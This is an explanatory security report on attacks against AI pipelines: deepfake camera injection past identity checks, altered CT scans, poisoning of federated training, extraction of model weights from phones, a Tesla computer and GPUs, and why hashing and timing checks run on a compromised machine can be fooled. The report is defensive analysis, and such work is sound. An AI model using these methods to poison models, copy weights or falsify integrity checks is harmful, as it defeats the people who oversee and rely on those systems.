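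China National Radio (2026) reported in November on a case that a Hangzhou court had published. Two people had obtained phone numbers, profile photos and identity details through a foreign social media app. They used AI to turn the photos into videos of nodding, blinking faces, and installed a virtual camera app that replaced the phone's own camera. This got them into other people's shopping accounts, and they sold the delivery addresses and basket contents they found there. They also passed identity checks for paying customers.

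Tools that feed false camera data to apps are easy to get. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) evaluated eight, of which three were free and five cost between about $10 and $3,000. Four intercepted the app's requests to the camera, three installed a false camera in the operating system, and one combined several methods. Half required a phone with the manufacturer's restrictions removed (called rooting on Android and jailbreaking on iPhones). Most responded too slowly to random instructions such as "smile now". The tools sometimes got past checks that ran in a web browser but generally failed against apps with built-in integrity checks.

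The Forum's researchers collected these tools between July 2024 and April 2025 and did not test them against every commercial product. Newer tools may work better. In August 2026, *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) described another tool, which presents stored photos and videos as a live camera feed. Biometric Update's *iProov warns of new deepfake injection tool for iOS* describes a tool that sends face swaps from a computer into the video stream of a jailbroken iPhone.

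### How common the attacks are

Most figures come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, which covers September 2025 to August 2026, reports that the number of injection attacks rose by 224 percent in a year and their rate by 40 percent. If the rate means the share of all checks, Entrust must have handled about 2.3 times as many checks as before (3.24 ÷ 1.4), and the 40 percent would better indicate how much the risk grew for any one company.

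iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) gives a much more dramatic figure. An increase of 1,151 percent means that iProov saw 12.5 times as many attacks on iOS devices in the second half of 2025 as in the second half of 2024. The increase in the first half of the year was only 14 percent. iProov's announcement does not give the number of attacks, so the growth may have started from a very small base.

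Neither company can count attacks that it failed to notice, and the growth figures do not show how often attacks succeed. Apart from court cases, the best evidence that attacks can succeed against commercial checks also comes from a vendor. iProov (2025) announced that its own testers had got injected face-swap images past a mobile identity check, and the public attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS then published the case.

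Software that looks for signs of AI in the picture can't detect all injected material. According to Entrust, a significant share consists of stolen but genuine photos and videos, which contain no signs of AI.

### Recognising a virtual camera

Software can also test the camera instead of the picture. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) used a web page to request unusual picture sizes and frame rates from the camera and measure its response. A real camera often needs time to adjust its hardware, whereas a virtual one only changes numbers in software. In one pair of sessions, the real camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one for four of the six changes.

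The researchers, who work for the identity-check company Verigram, trained a model on such measurements and tested it on part of a set of 32,812 sessions, 2,812 of them attacks. The results depended heavily on how strict they made it:

| Virtual cameras missed | Real users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even at the mildest setting, most of the model's alarms would be false where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, the model would catch 90 but also reject about 1,445 real users, so only about 6 percent of its alarms would be correct. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend using the model as one layer of defence among several, and report that more training data improved the results. Attackers could add artificial delays to a virtual camera, although the researchers doubt this would be worth the effort.

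### The European specification and its successors

Vendors' test results are hard to compare unless laboratories use the same method. In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published a test method, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099). It is a provisional specification, valid at first for three years.

Carta, who edited it, explains that it distinguishes the method of injection, such as a virtual camera, from the material injected, such as a face swap. A product needs defences against both. The laboratory first looks for an attack that works and then tries to reproduce it. The three levels of testing are basic, substantial and high. Carta adds that no system is invulnerable.

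iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* says that its product passed at the high level, blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing and rejected 1.3 percent of real users. The specification allows up to 15 percent, according to iProov (2026). This is far better than Verigram's result, but Verigram tested a single layer and iProov a complete product. A laboratory also stops after a fixed number of days, while criminals can keep trying.

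The specification does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, according to its Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). A product could therefore pass even if the phone's secure chip had a flaw.

ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard based on the European one, is still a working draft, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. ETSI's rules for remote identity checks, ETSI 119 461, already require tests against injection, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

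Government tests may eventually provide figures independent of vendors. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested liveness detection with fakes shown to a real camera. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes large differences between products. According to Kimery's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026), the department extended its programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September 2026.

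### Medical scanners, industrial controllers and cars

A false image can do more harm in a hospital than in an identity check. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel trained a neural network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. To show that an attacker could reach the scans, they got a hospital's permission to secretly place a small computer in its radiology network, then used it to intercept and alter images on their way from the scanner.

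In a separate test, three radiologists read altered scans without knowing about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the scans with an added tumour and found no cancer in 94 percent of those with a tumour removed. After the researchers told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the scans with added tumours and 87 percent of those with tumours removed. An AI screening program misjudged every altered scan the researchers gave it. Encrypting and signing the scans as they leave the scanner would stop an intruder on the network, but not one who controlled the scanner's own computer.

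The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, used false sensor data in a real attack on industrial controllers, though no AI was involved. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The malware recorded sensor readings during normal operation and replayed them during the attack, so the operators saw nothing unusual. An AI model monitoring the plant for faults would have received the same false readings.

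Cars and other machines can compare readings from several sensors. If a camera shows an empty road while the radar detects an obstacle, the software can slow the car down. This helps against an attacker who controls only the camera, but one who controls the computer that combines the readings can falsify all of them consistently.

### False contributions to shared training

Compromised phones can also corrupt a model that many phones train together. In federated training, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. A compromised phone can train on false data or invent its changes. If the server averages the changes from n phones, each phone has a weight of 1/n, but an attacker can cancel this out by multiplying the false changes by n. In a 2018 simulation by Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight malicious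 participants out of 80,000 were enough to make a word-prediction model give the attacker's chosen word about half the time in the targeted sentences. The server can limit the size of each contribution, though an attacker may still succeed with smaller changes over many rounds. Some systems also hide individual contributions from the server to protect privacy, which makes false ones harder to find.

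### Checking the phone

Many banking and identity apps look for signs of a modified phone, such as files left by rooting tools or an unfamiliar camera driver. These checks catch careless attackers. The World Economic Forum found that most injection tools were poorly hidden and that traces of rooting could consistently be recovered. But the app relies on the operating system to report which files and drivers exist, and a modified system can return false results. An attacker can also alter the app so that it skips the check or always reports a clean result.

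A stronger check uses the phone's secure hardware, which holds a signing key that the operating system cannot read. With key attestation, this hardware signs a statement about the software the phone loaded at startup, and the company's server verifies it. Google's Play Integrity service uses such evidence to assess Android phones. For years, modified phones could often pass its standard check by posing as older models, from which Google accepted weaker evidence. In 2025 Google began to require hardware evidence from phones with Android 13 or later.

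Attackers can get around this requirement with signing keys leaked from genuine phones. Manufacturers traditionally put the same key in at least 100,000 phones so that it could not identify a single owner. One leaked key therefore lets many modified phones pass as genuine. If Google revokes it, honest owners whose phones have the same key can fail the check too. Newer phones receive their own short-lived certificates, which limits the damage from a leak.

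Even if the key stays secret, the statement mainly covers the software that was present when the phone started. It may not change if an attacker breaks into the kernel later, and it does not change if someone replaces the signal from the sensor. Apple warns developers that its App Attest service cannot reliably identify a phone with a compromised operating system. Ordinary web pages generally cannot use these services, so a company that lets customers verify themselves in a browser gives up this protection.

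Camera firmware could sign its own statement, which would protect more of the picture's path. Experts quoted by Biometric Update consider this technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

Some cameras for photographers already sign each picture as they save it. They follow C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, developed by a group of technology and media companies. The camera computes a hash of the picture and signs it with a private key, so anyone can check which device produced the file and whether it has changed since.

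The signature does not show that the scene was real. If someone photographs a screen displaying an AI-generated picture, the camera produces a valid signature, because it did take that photograph. Some Sony cameras also record depth information, which can reveal that the subject was flat. A signature also cannot be more reliable than the camera software that controls what is signed.

In September 2025, a mistake in that software let a Nikon Z6III sign a picture taken with another camera. The photographer Adam Horshack had two Z6IIIs, only one of which could sign pictures. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes how he used the other one to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" and moved the memory card to the signing camera. He then used its multiple-exposure mode to combine the stored picture with a new one taken with the lens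 cap on. The black exposure added nothing visible, so the result looked just like the first picture. The camera signed it, and an official online tool accepted it as authentic.

Horshack then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's own file format and had the camera sign that too. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen.

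Nikon suspended its signing service on 5 September, but this only stopped more users from installing certificates on their cameras. Nikon later revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation works only if the software that verifies a picture also checks for revoked certificates. heise online's *Photo news* reports that Horshack showed some verification sites still accepted the forged pictures.

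## Extracting models from phones and embedded devices

A company that puts an AI model into a phone app, camera or car also gives its customers a copy of the weights. Companies still do this so that the AI works without a network connection and users' data can stay on the device.

Encrypting the model file only delays theft. A device owner who controls the operating system can wait until the product decrypts the weights and then copy them from memory without breaking the cipher, so a stronger one would not help.

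### Models in mobile apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how well app developers protected their models. The study searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores for AI libraries and model files, and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. In 602 of these (41 percent), the models were not encrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy the weights.

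The researchers identified encrypted files by measuring each file's entropy, a measure of unpredictability from 0 to 8. Encrypted data looks random and scores almost exactly 8, while unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

They then ran apps with encrypted models and searched the phone's memory for decrypted copies, which they found in 66 percent of cases. Some developers had encrypted their models several times or encrypted the app's code as well, but the weights still appeared in memory unencrypted. The researchers deliberately used simple tools, so a skilled attacker would probably have extracted more.

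The 18 different models extracted in this way appeared in 347 apps, because many developers license models from specialist companies such as SenseTime and Face++. Some of the models performed face recognition or liveness detection. A fraudster who has a copy of a bank's liveness model can test fake videos on it privately and send the bank only those that pass.

These percentages are several years old, and developers may protect more of their models now. However, an app that decrypts its model in ordinary memory is still open to the same attack.

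### Glitching Tesla's driving computer

Copying a model from memory requires control of the operating system, and many embedded devices refuse to start modified software. In 2023 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin got around this restriction on Tesla's Autopilot computer with voltage glitching, a form of fault injection. A very brief drop in voltage can make a processor calculate a wrong result or skip an instruction. If that happens while the processor is checking a signature, it may accept software that it should reject.

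The equipment was cheap, but the attack took months to prepare. According to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*, the three doctoral students bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer, and Notebookcheck puts the cost of their tools at 600 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) describes several months of adjustments to produce the right voltage drop, followed by many hours of attempts to hit a window of 25 millionths of a second. The computer then started a recovery version of Linux that allowed remote login.

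The attack gave the team root access. In the announcement of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), they reported that they could extract code, user data and a unique key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. Some of the stored data remained encrypted. Keysight considers the method basic and thinks any professional hardware laboratory could repeat it, though it sells test equipment for this purpose.

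That computer was Hardware 3, which Tesla introduced in 2019. Its successor, Hardware 4, had no new protection against the attack. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report 292 successes in 60,083 attempts on one chip. The test took half an hour at about 33 attempts per second, or roughly one success every six seconds. This excludes the time spent preparing the board.

Tesla cars with Hardware 4 download the model weights in encrypted form, and the computer decrypts them only inside the secure memory of its AI processor. However, the decryption key also appears unencrypted in the memory of another processor on the chip, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the data an attacker can extract. With the key, an attacker could decrypt the downloaded file without reaching the secure memory. The team does not report running a copied model.

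The chip's most basic keys appeared to be safe because a dedicated circuit uses them for encryption without placing them in memory that software can read. The team recommends handling other keys the same way.

A difficult attack on one device can also make it much easier to attack others. Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes how a researcher used fault injection to copy the startup code built into an NVIDIA Tegra X2 chip. The code contained a flaw that an attacker can exploit through the USB port without fault injection. Nobody can patch it because the code is a permanent part of the chip. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, including those in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers.

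### Reading weights from electromagnetic signals

An attacker can also recover weights by measuring the electromagnetic field around the chip, without breaking into the device's software. The field varies slightly with the data the chip is processing. *BarraCUDA* describes such an attack on two small NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano.

To calculate a layer's output, the GPU multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products step by step:

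new sum = previous sum + weight × input.

If the attacker knows the input and the previous sum, the weight is the only unknown. There are about 35,000 possible 16-bit values between −5 and 5, the range that contains most weights in such models. For each value, the attacker calculates the new sum and predicts the signal strength from the number of bits that would change in the stored sum. The attacker then compares these predictions with measurements for many inputs. The correct value matches best, and the attacker can go on to the next weight.

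The signal is faint because a GPU does many calculations at once, so the attack needs a very large number of measurements. On the Jetson Nano, the researchers recorded up to 20 million runs over ten days and extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition model. On the Orin Nano, extracting 316 weights from the first layer took up to 3 million runs and one day. They removed each board's heat sink, placed a small probe near the chip and recorded the signal with a fast laboratory oscilloscope. They also needed to know the model's architecture, and used an identical board to learn where each weight affected the signal.

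The researchers did not extract a whole model. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, and even the better result covers only about 0.2 percent of them. At six minutes per weight, the calculations for the rest would take one computer about 60 years, although many computers could share the work. The Orin Nano is also harder to attack in deeper layers, because it adds four products at once there. The attacker has to guess four 8-bit weights together, which gives 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero would avoid this, but the researchers did not show that it works in deeper layers.

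They believe a well-funded company or state could extract a full model. NVIDIA responded by advising users to prevent physical access to the boards. This is sensible for someone who runs a board in a locked room, but it does not help a manufacturer whose customers may be the attackers.

The BarraCUDA attack requires the attacker to know the model's architecture in advance. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered architectures, but not weights, from a different chip, Google's Edge TPU. They ran about 5,500 possible versions of a model's first layer on the chip and recorded the signal from each. The version whose signal best matched the victim's gave them the type and settings of that layer. They kept this layer fixed and repeated the process for the next one. Each layer took about three hours, so a model with 75 layers would take more than nine days.

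Across 18 models, the researchers identified the layers' settings with an average accuracy of 99.91 percent. The errors were small, such as finding 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. But they could not always tell from the signal which earlier layers fed into a later one, and they assumed that an attacker would guess these connections correctly. The attacker must also be able to run other models on the device, which a locked product may not allow. The equipment included a sensitive probe on a motorised table, an oscilloscope and a device that detected the start of each calculation.

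Chip and software designers can make such measurements less useful by randomising the order of the multiplications or adding dummy operations. They can also combine the data with random numbers so that the signal no longer depends directly on the weights. These measures generally slow the model down. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at how to add side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs.

### Secure hardware in phones

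Phones have several protections against an owner who controls the operating system. Arm's TrustZone, which most Android phones have, divides the system into a normal world for Android and its apps and a secure world with its own small operating system. The hardware prevents the normal world, including Android's kernel, from reading the secure world's memory. If a model runs entirely in the secure world, the owner of a rooted phone cannot copy its decrypted weights from ordinary memory. But manufacturers usually reserve little memory for the secure world, often tens of megabytes, and decide which programs may run there, so most app developers cannot use it for their models.

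Some newer Android phones can also run protected virtual machines. A small hypervisor beneath Android prevents the kernel from reading their memory. These virtual machines can use more memory than the secure world typically has, but they generally cannot use the phone's GPU or NPU directly, so large models run slowly in them.

A secure element is a separate chip that stores keys and resists physical tampering. It can be set to release a key only if the phone has started with approved software. But it is far too small to run a model, so the phone has to decrypt the weights somewhere else.

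TrustZone and protected virtual machines mainly defend against software attacks. They do not by themselves stop an attacker from glitching the processor or measuring its electromagnetic field.

### Shielding only part of a network

TrustZone's secure world is an example of a trusted execution environment (TEE). Zhang, Gong and colleagues report in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) that running a whole neural network inside a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. They tested three image-recognition models on a desktop computer with SGX, Intel's version of a TEE. Real-time use requires about 30 images per second. The models processed 1.6 to 7.7 images per second inside the TEE and 103 to 495 on an unprotected GPU.

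Researchers had therefore proposed keeping only some of a model's layers or weights in the TEE and running the rest on the GPU, where the device's owner can read them. They expected the exposed part to be of little use without the part in the TEE.

Zhang and colleagues objected that the attacker can often find a good substitute for the missing part. Developers usually download a public model and train it further on their own data, which leaves it similar to the original. An attacker can download the same public model and copy the exposed weights into it. The attacker then gives the protected model some pictures, records its answers and trains the copy to match them. In the tests, the attacker used less than 1 percent as many pictures as the victim's training data contained.

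The table shows how accurate the stolen copies were for five shielding methods, averaged over three models and four image datasets. A value of 1 means the copy was no more accurate than one made when the whole model was in the TEE.

| Method | Part kept in the TEE | Relative accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers, with the exposed weights disguised | 4.28 |
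| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights and non-linear layers | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 |
| Full shielding | Everything | 1.00 |

For example, one model sorted pictures into ten categories with 95.9 percent accuracy. The stolen copy reached 93.9 percent when Serdab protected the model, but only 19.9 percent when the model was fully shielded. ShadowNet failed because the attacker could recover 95 percent of the disguised weights by comparing them with those of the public model.

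Attackers could also use the exposed weights to infer whether the developer had trained the model on a particular picture. They were right about 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Shielding more of the model makes theft harder, but it loses most of the speed that partial shielding was meant to preserve. To make theft as hard as with full shielding, four of the methods had to keep an average of 82 to 95 percent of the computation in the TEE. The necessary share varied so much between models and data sets that a developer would have to test each case separately.

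The attack needs a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture, so it would probably work less well against a company that trained its own unusual design from scratch.

### TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues argue that partial shielding fails because training on private data changes weights throughout the model, so any exposed part reveals some of what the model learned. Their method, TEESlice, separates the public and private parts before training. The developer leaves the public model unchanged, adds small groups of layers called slices to it, and trains only the slices on private data. The software then removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1 percent of the original model's. The GPU runs most of the public model, and the TEE runs the slices and the non-linear layers.

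The two parts have to exchange intermediate results, which could reveal what the slices do. The TEE therefore adds a random mask r to each intermediate result h before sending it to the GPU. The GPU applies a layer g, which is linear, so the TEE can remove the effect of the mask afterwards:

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h).

The real calculation uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, so that the masked values look random. The TEE can also check the GPU's work without repeating it. If the layer multiplies h by a matrix W, the TEE chooses a random vector s and calculates Ws in advance. It then checks that the GPU's result multiplied by s equals h multiplied by Ws, which takes far less work than multiplying h by W.

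Stolen copies of models protected by TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies stolen under full shielding, and attackers could do no better than guess which pictures the developer had used for training. The TEE performed 4.95 percent of the computation on average. Excluding one older model that became more accurate, the protected models lost 0.34 percent of their accuracy. They processed 41 to 86 images per second, about 18 times as many as with full shielding, but were 1.4 to 12 times slower than on an unprotected GPU.

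These speeds were measured on the desktop computer, so a phone with TrustZone may perform quite differently. They also exclude the work of preparing the masks. Each mask is safe to use only once, and calculating g(r) takes as much computation as running the layer. Zhang and colleagues suggest doing this in advance, either in the TEE or on the model provider's computers. That could suit a phone app used a few times a day, but it would be harder for a car that processes video continuously.

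The researchers also tried TEESlice on BART, a language model, with three text-classification tasks. The stolen copies averaged 55.5 percent accuracy, compared with 56.1 percent under full shielding and 81.5 percent without protection. The researchers suggest that developers could protect much larger language models by keeping a LoRA adapter in the TEE and leaving the public model outside, but they did not test this.

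Even with full shielding, the device's owner can query the model many times and train an imitation on its answers. TEESlice does not try to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the TEE leaks nothing, so their results do not show whether the slices would withstand electromagnetic measurements like those in BarraCUDA.

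## What software-only defences can and cannot do

Hashes of a model's weights, tests for rooted phones and encrypted model files all fail against someone who controls the machine. A program reads and reports everything through the layers beneath it, so an intruder in one of those layers can control what it finds. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with more sophisticated software on the same machine, mostly without success. Mathematical methods can solve it, but only if another machine does the checking.

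### Checks that run on the machine they check

Suppose an operator installs a program that hashes the weights in memory every hour and reports whether they match the original. An intruder who controls the kernel can defeat it at every step:

1. The program finds the weights through a page table. The kernel writes that table, so it can direct the program to a clean copy while the model uses altered weights elsewhere.
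2. The program calculates the hash. The kernel can change the program's instructions or overwrite the result.
3. The program sends its report through the network driver, where the kernel can replace it. A signature does not prevent this if the signing key is in memory the kernel can read.

A clean machine and a skilfully compromised one therefore send the same report. If 1 percent of the operator's servers are compromised and every intruder falsifies the check, 1 percent of the servers that report no problem are still compromised, and the operator has learned nothing. If only half of the intruders falsify it, the share falls to about 0.5 percent. Local checks are worth running because they catch careless intruders, but they cannot show that a machine is clean.

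The operator can move the check down a layer. A hypervisor can inspect a virtual machine's memory without relying on that machine's kernel, so an intruder would have to control the hypervisor or the firmware to falsify the result, but nothing then checks the hypervisor. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that a clever attacker can manipulate evidence that covers only a few components, and they argue for collecting it from several layers. The lowest layer still has to be trusted because nothing beneath it can check it, which is why hardware attestation starts from a small fixed part of the chip.

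### Thompson's compiler

Reading the source code of every program would not solve the problem either. Thompson (1984) explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, by describing an attack on a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor.

Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and inserted a backdoor while compiling it. The login program then accepted either the user's password or one known to Thompson. The login program's source code looked normal, but anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the change.

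The compiler was written in the language it translated, so the old version had to compile each new one. Thompson made the compiler also recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete the changes from the source code. Every later compiler still contained the backdoor, although no source code showed it.

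Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code. The same attack could target any program that handles other programs, and it is harder to detect at lower levels of the system. Thompson thought a well-made bug in microcode, the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions, would be "almost impossible to detect." An AI server relies on compiled libraries and drivers, and an infected compiler could weaken them without leaving a trace in their published source code.

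David A. Wheeler set out a defence against backdoored compilers in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, this second result should match the suspect compiler's executable bit for bit. The test works because the unrelated compiler does not contain the same backdoor, and the tester can run that compiler on a different machine.

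### The gap between loading and use

Companies can run many checks on a model before they accept it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that verifies signed statements about a model's training data, code and software, each tied to a hash of the exact file. The gate also scans for embedded code and quarantines models with too little evidence. This should stop many of the malicious files that people upload to model-sharing sites. However, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such checks cannot reliably find a backdoor in the weights. They have so far published a design and a test plan, but no results.

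Even a perfect check of a model file cannot detect changes to the copy in memory. If an operator verifies and loads a model at 9:00 and an intruder changes one weight in memory at 9:01, the file will still have the right hash six months later, although the service has been using the altered model all that time. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and Eclypsium's demonstration exploited it.

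Repeating the check on the copy in memory helps against an attacker who flips bits from another program. Such an attacker usually cannot tell when the check runs or flip the bits back in time, so checking every minute limits the damage to about a minute. Repeated checks do not help against an intruder in the kernel. The kernel has to start the checking program, so the intruder can restore the original weights during each check, even if the checks run at random times.

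Hashing the kernel's code also fails to detect attacks that reuse that code without changing it. In *Return-Oriented Rootkits* (2009), Hund, Holz and Freiling automated such an attack, which runs short pieces of existing kernel code in an order the attacker chooses. The attacker supplies only data, chiefly a list of addresses that sets this order, so the code's hash stays correct.

### Timing the check

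Software attestation is meant to detect a compromised machine by how long it takes to answer. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends a random number to the machine under test. That machine computes a checksum of its own checking code, reading memory in an order that depends on the number, and must reply within a strict time limit. An intruder who has altered the code must redirect every read to a clean copy to get the right checksum, which takes extra time. For example, if the redirection adds one instruction to a loop of 20, a check that normally takes one second takes roughly 50 milliseconds longer.

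SWATT applied this idea to small embedded devices in 2004. A year later, *Pioneer*, by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, extended it to an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon processor and used it to protect a program that searched for hidden changes to the kernel. That program detected every publicly known rootkit for the Linux version tested. Unlike a hash taken when software is loaded, the method can test software that is already running.

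Its assumptions are strict. The verifier must know the exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay. The machine must have a single processor, run one thread at a time and be unable to get help from a faster computer. The intruder must not have altered the firmware of a network card or disk controller, and must not use DMA to change memory between the check and the program's start. Seshadri and colleagues also could not prove that their checksum code was the fastest possible, and a faster version would give an intruder spare time to hide.

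Few AI servers meet these conditions, because they contain many processors and have fast connections to other servers. The 2005 blog post *Pioneer and Virtualization* also argues that a hypervisor running beneath the tested system could defeat the method, and cites VMware's existing product as proof.

*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) describes working attacks on ordinary wireless sensors. In one, malicious code moves out of program memory before the check, hides in data memory that the check does not cover, and then reinstalls itself using pieces of the legitimate code. In another, the attacker compresses the legitimate program to make room for the malicious code, and decompresses the parts that the check reads. The paper also reports specific weaknesses in SWATT and in ICE, a related family of methods. Two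 of SWATT's designers disputed some of these findings in 2010. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) makes the broader objection that SWATT and Pioneer give no proven limit on how much extra work an attacker can hide.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) applied timing checks to an NVIDIA A100. The verifier runs on the same server as the GPU, so messages take only about 500 nanoseconds to cross the bus. The checking code occupies all of the GPU's processing units and registers, its fastest storage. An intruder who needs an extra register has to use shared memory instead, which takes about 30 clock cycles to reach rather than four. But the verifier runs inside Intel's SGX, a hardware TEE, so this is not a purely software defence. The method also assumes that the GPU driver has not been compromised, and the driver is among the components that an intruder in the kernel can change most easily.

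*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences between GPUs to help a customer identify a particular card. This could reveal that a cloud company had swapped the card, but not that someone had changed the software on it.

### Hiding secrets in scrambled code

If the owner of a machine can read everything in its memory, a developer might try to obfuscate the program, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. For instance, an app developer could mix a decryption key into the code instead of storing it as a separate number.

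*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2001) proved that no method can turn all programs into "virtual black boxes". If a program is a virtual black box, anything someone could efficiently work out from its scrambled code, they could also work out just by giving it inputs and seeing its outputs.

The proof starts with two programs, C and D. C contains two long random numbers, a and b, and returns b when its input is a and zero otherwise. D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs a secret if the result is b. Someone who can only query C and D has almost no chance of guessing a, so D will almost certainly not output the secret. But someone who has the code of C, however scrambled, can give it to D. Scrambling must not change what a program does, so the scrambled C still returns b for a, and D outputs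 the secret. The full proof combines the two programs into one and handles limits on the size of inputs.

The result also holds for methods that only approximately preserve a program's behaviour. Under common assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, it even holds for shallow circuits whose units output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. These circuits resemble very simple neural networks. But Barak and colleagues describe their counterexamples as somewhat contrived, and they do not show that every useful program is impossible to protect.

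Obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide secrets in its code, works well in some special cases. For example, a login program can store a hash of a password instead of the password, so that reading its code does not reveal a strong password. Researchers have also constructed a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes the scrambled versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour look alike. It is still far too slow for a neural network and does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. Practical methods without proofs of security have a poor record. In 2002 Stanley Chow and colleagues published a way to hide a key inside code for the AES cipher, and other researchers extracted the key two years later.

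Even perfect obfuscation would not stop a thief from copying an AI model and running it without finding the weights inside it.

### Checking a multiplication elsewhere

The argument against self-checks does not apply when a trustworthy computer checks the result. If that computer had to repeat the whole calculation, there would be little point in using the untrusted machine, but some calculations take much less work to check than to perform. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network, is one of them.

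The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard test in the 1970s. Suppose a server has multiplied two n × n matrices, A and B, and returned C. The checker chooses a list r of n random zeros and ones, and compares

A(Br) with Cr.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² multiplications, so the comparison takes about 3n². Multiplying A by B in the usual way takes n³.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), so the checker finds the error. With r = (1, 1), the results are (41, 93) and (41, 94), which also differ. With r = (1, 0) or (0, 0), the wrong column is multiplied by zero, so the checker misses the error. The test therefore catches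 this error half of the time.

The check does at least as well for any error. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d. The checker multiplies the row containing d by the random vector r and adds up the products. With the other entries of r fixed, the sum has one value if the entry for d's column is 0, and that value plus d if it is 1. At most one of these sums can be zero, so a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/2.

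After 20 rounds with fresh random lists, the probability that a wrong product C passes is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about a billion multiplications, while computing the product takes 69 billion. The server has to return C before it learns the random lists, or it could choose an error that passes the check.

Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh presented in 2019, uses this test to run a neural network on an untrusted GPU. A TEE on the same server checks the GPU's results and calculates the non-linear steps itself. As in TEESlice, the TEE multiplies the weights by a secret random list s in advance, so checking a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs takes about 8,200 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Slalom also draws s from a large range of whole numbers instead of only 0 and 1. With a million possible values,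 a single round has at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error.

Slalom can hide the inputs from the GPU with random masks, as TEESlice later did. In tests on image-recognition models, it was 6 to 20 times faster than running everything inside the TEE without the masks, and 4 to 11 times faster with them. Slalom protects the correctness of the answer and the secrecy of the input, but it does not keep the model secret, because the GPU still holds the weights in readable form. The checker also relies on hardware isolation. To run the same check on their own machine, a customer would have to receive the result of every layer, which would be a lot of data for a large model.

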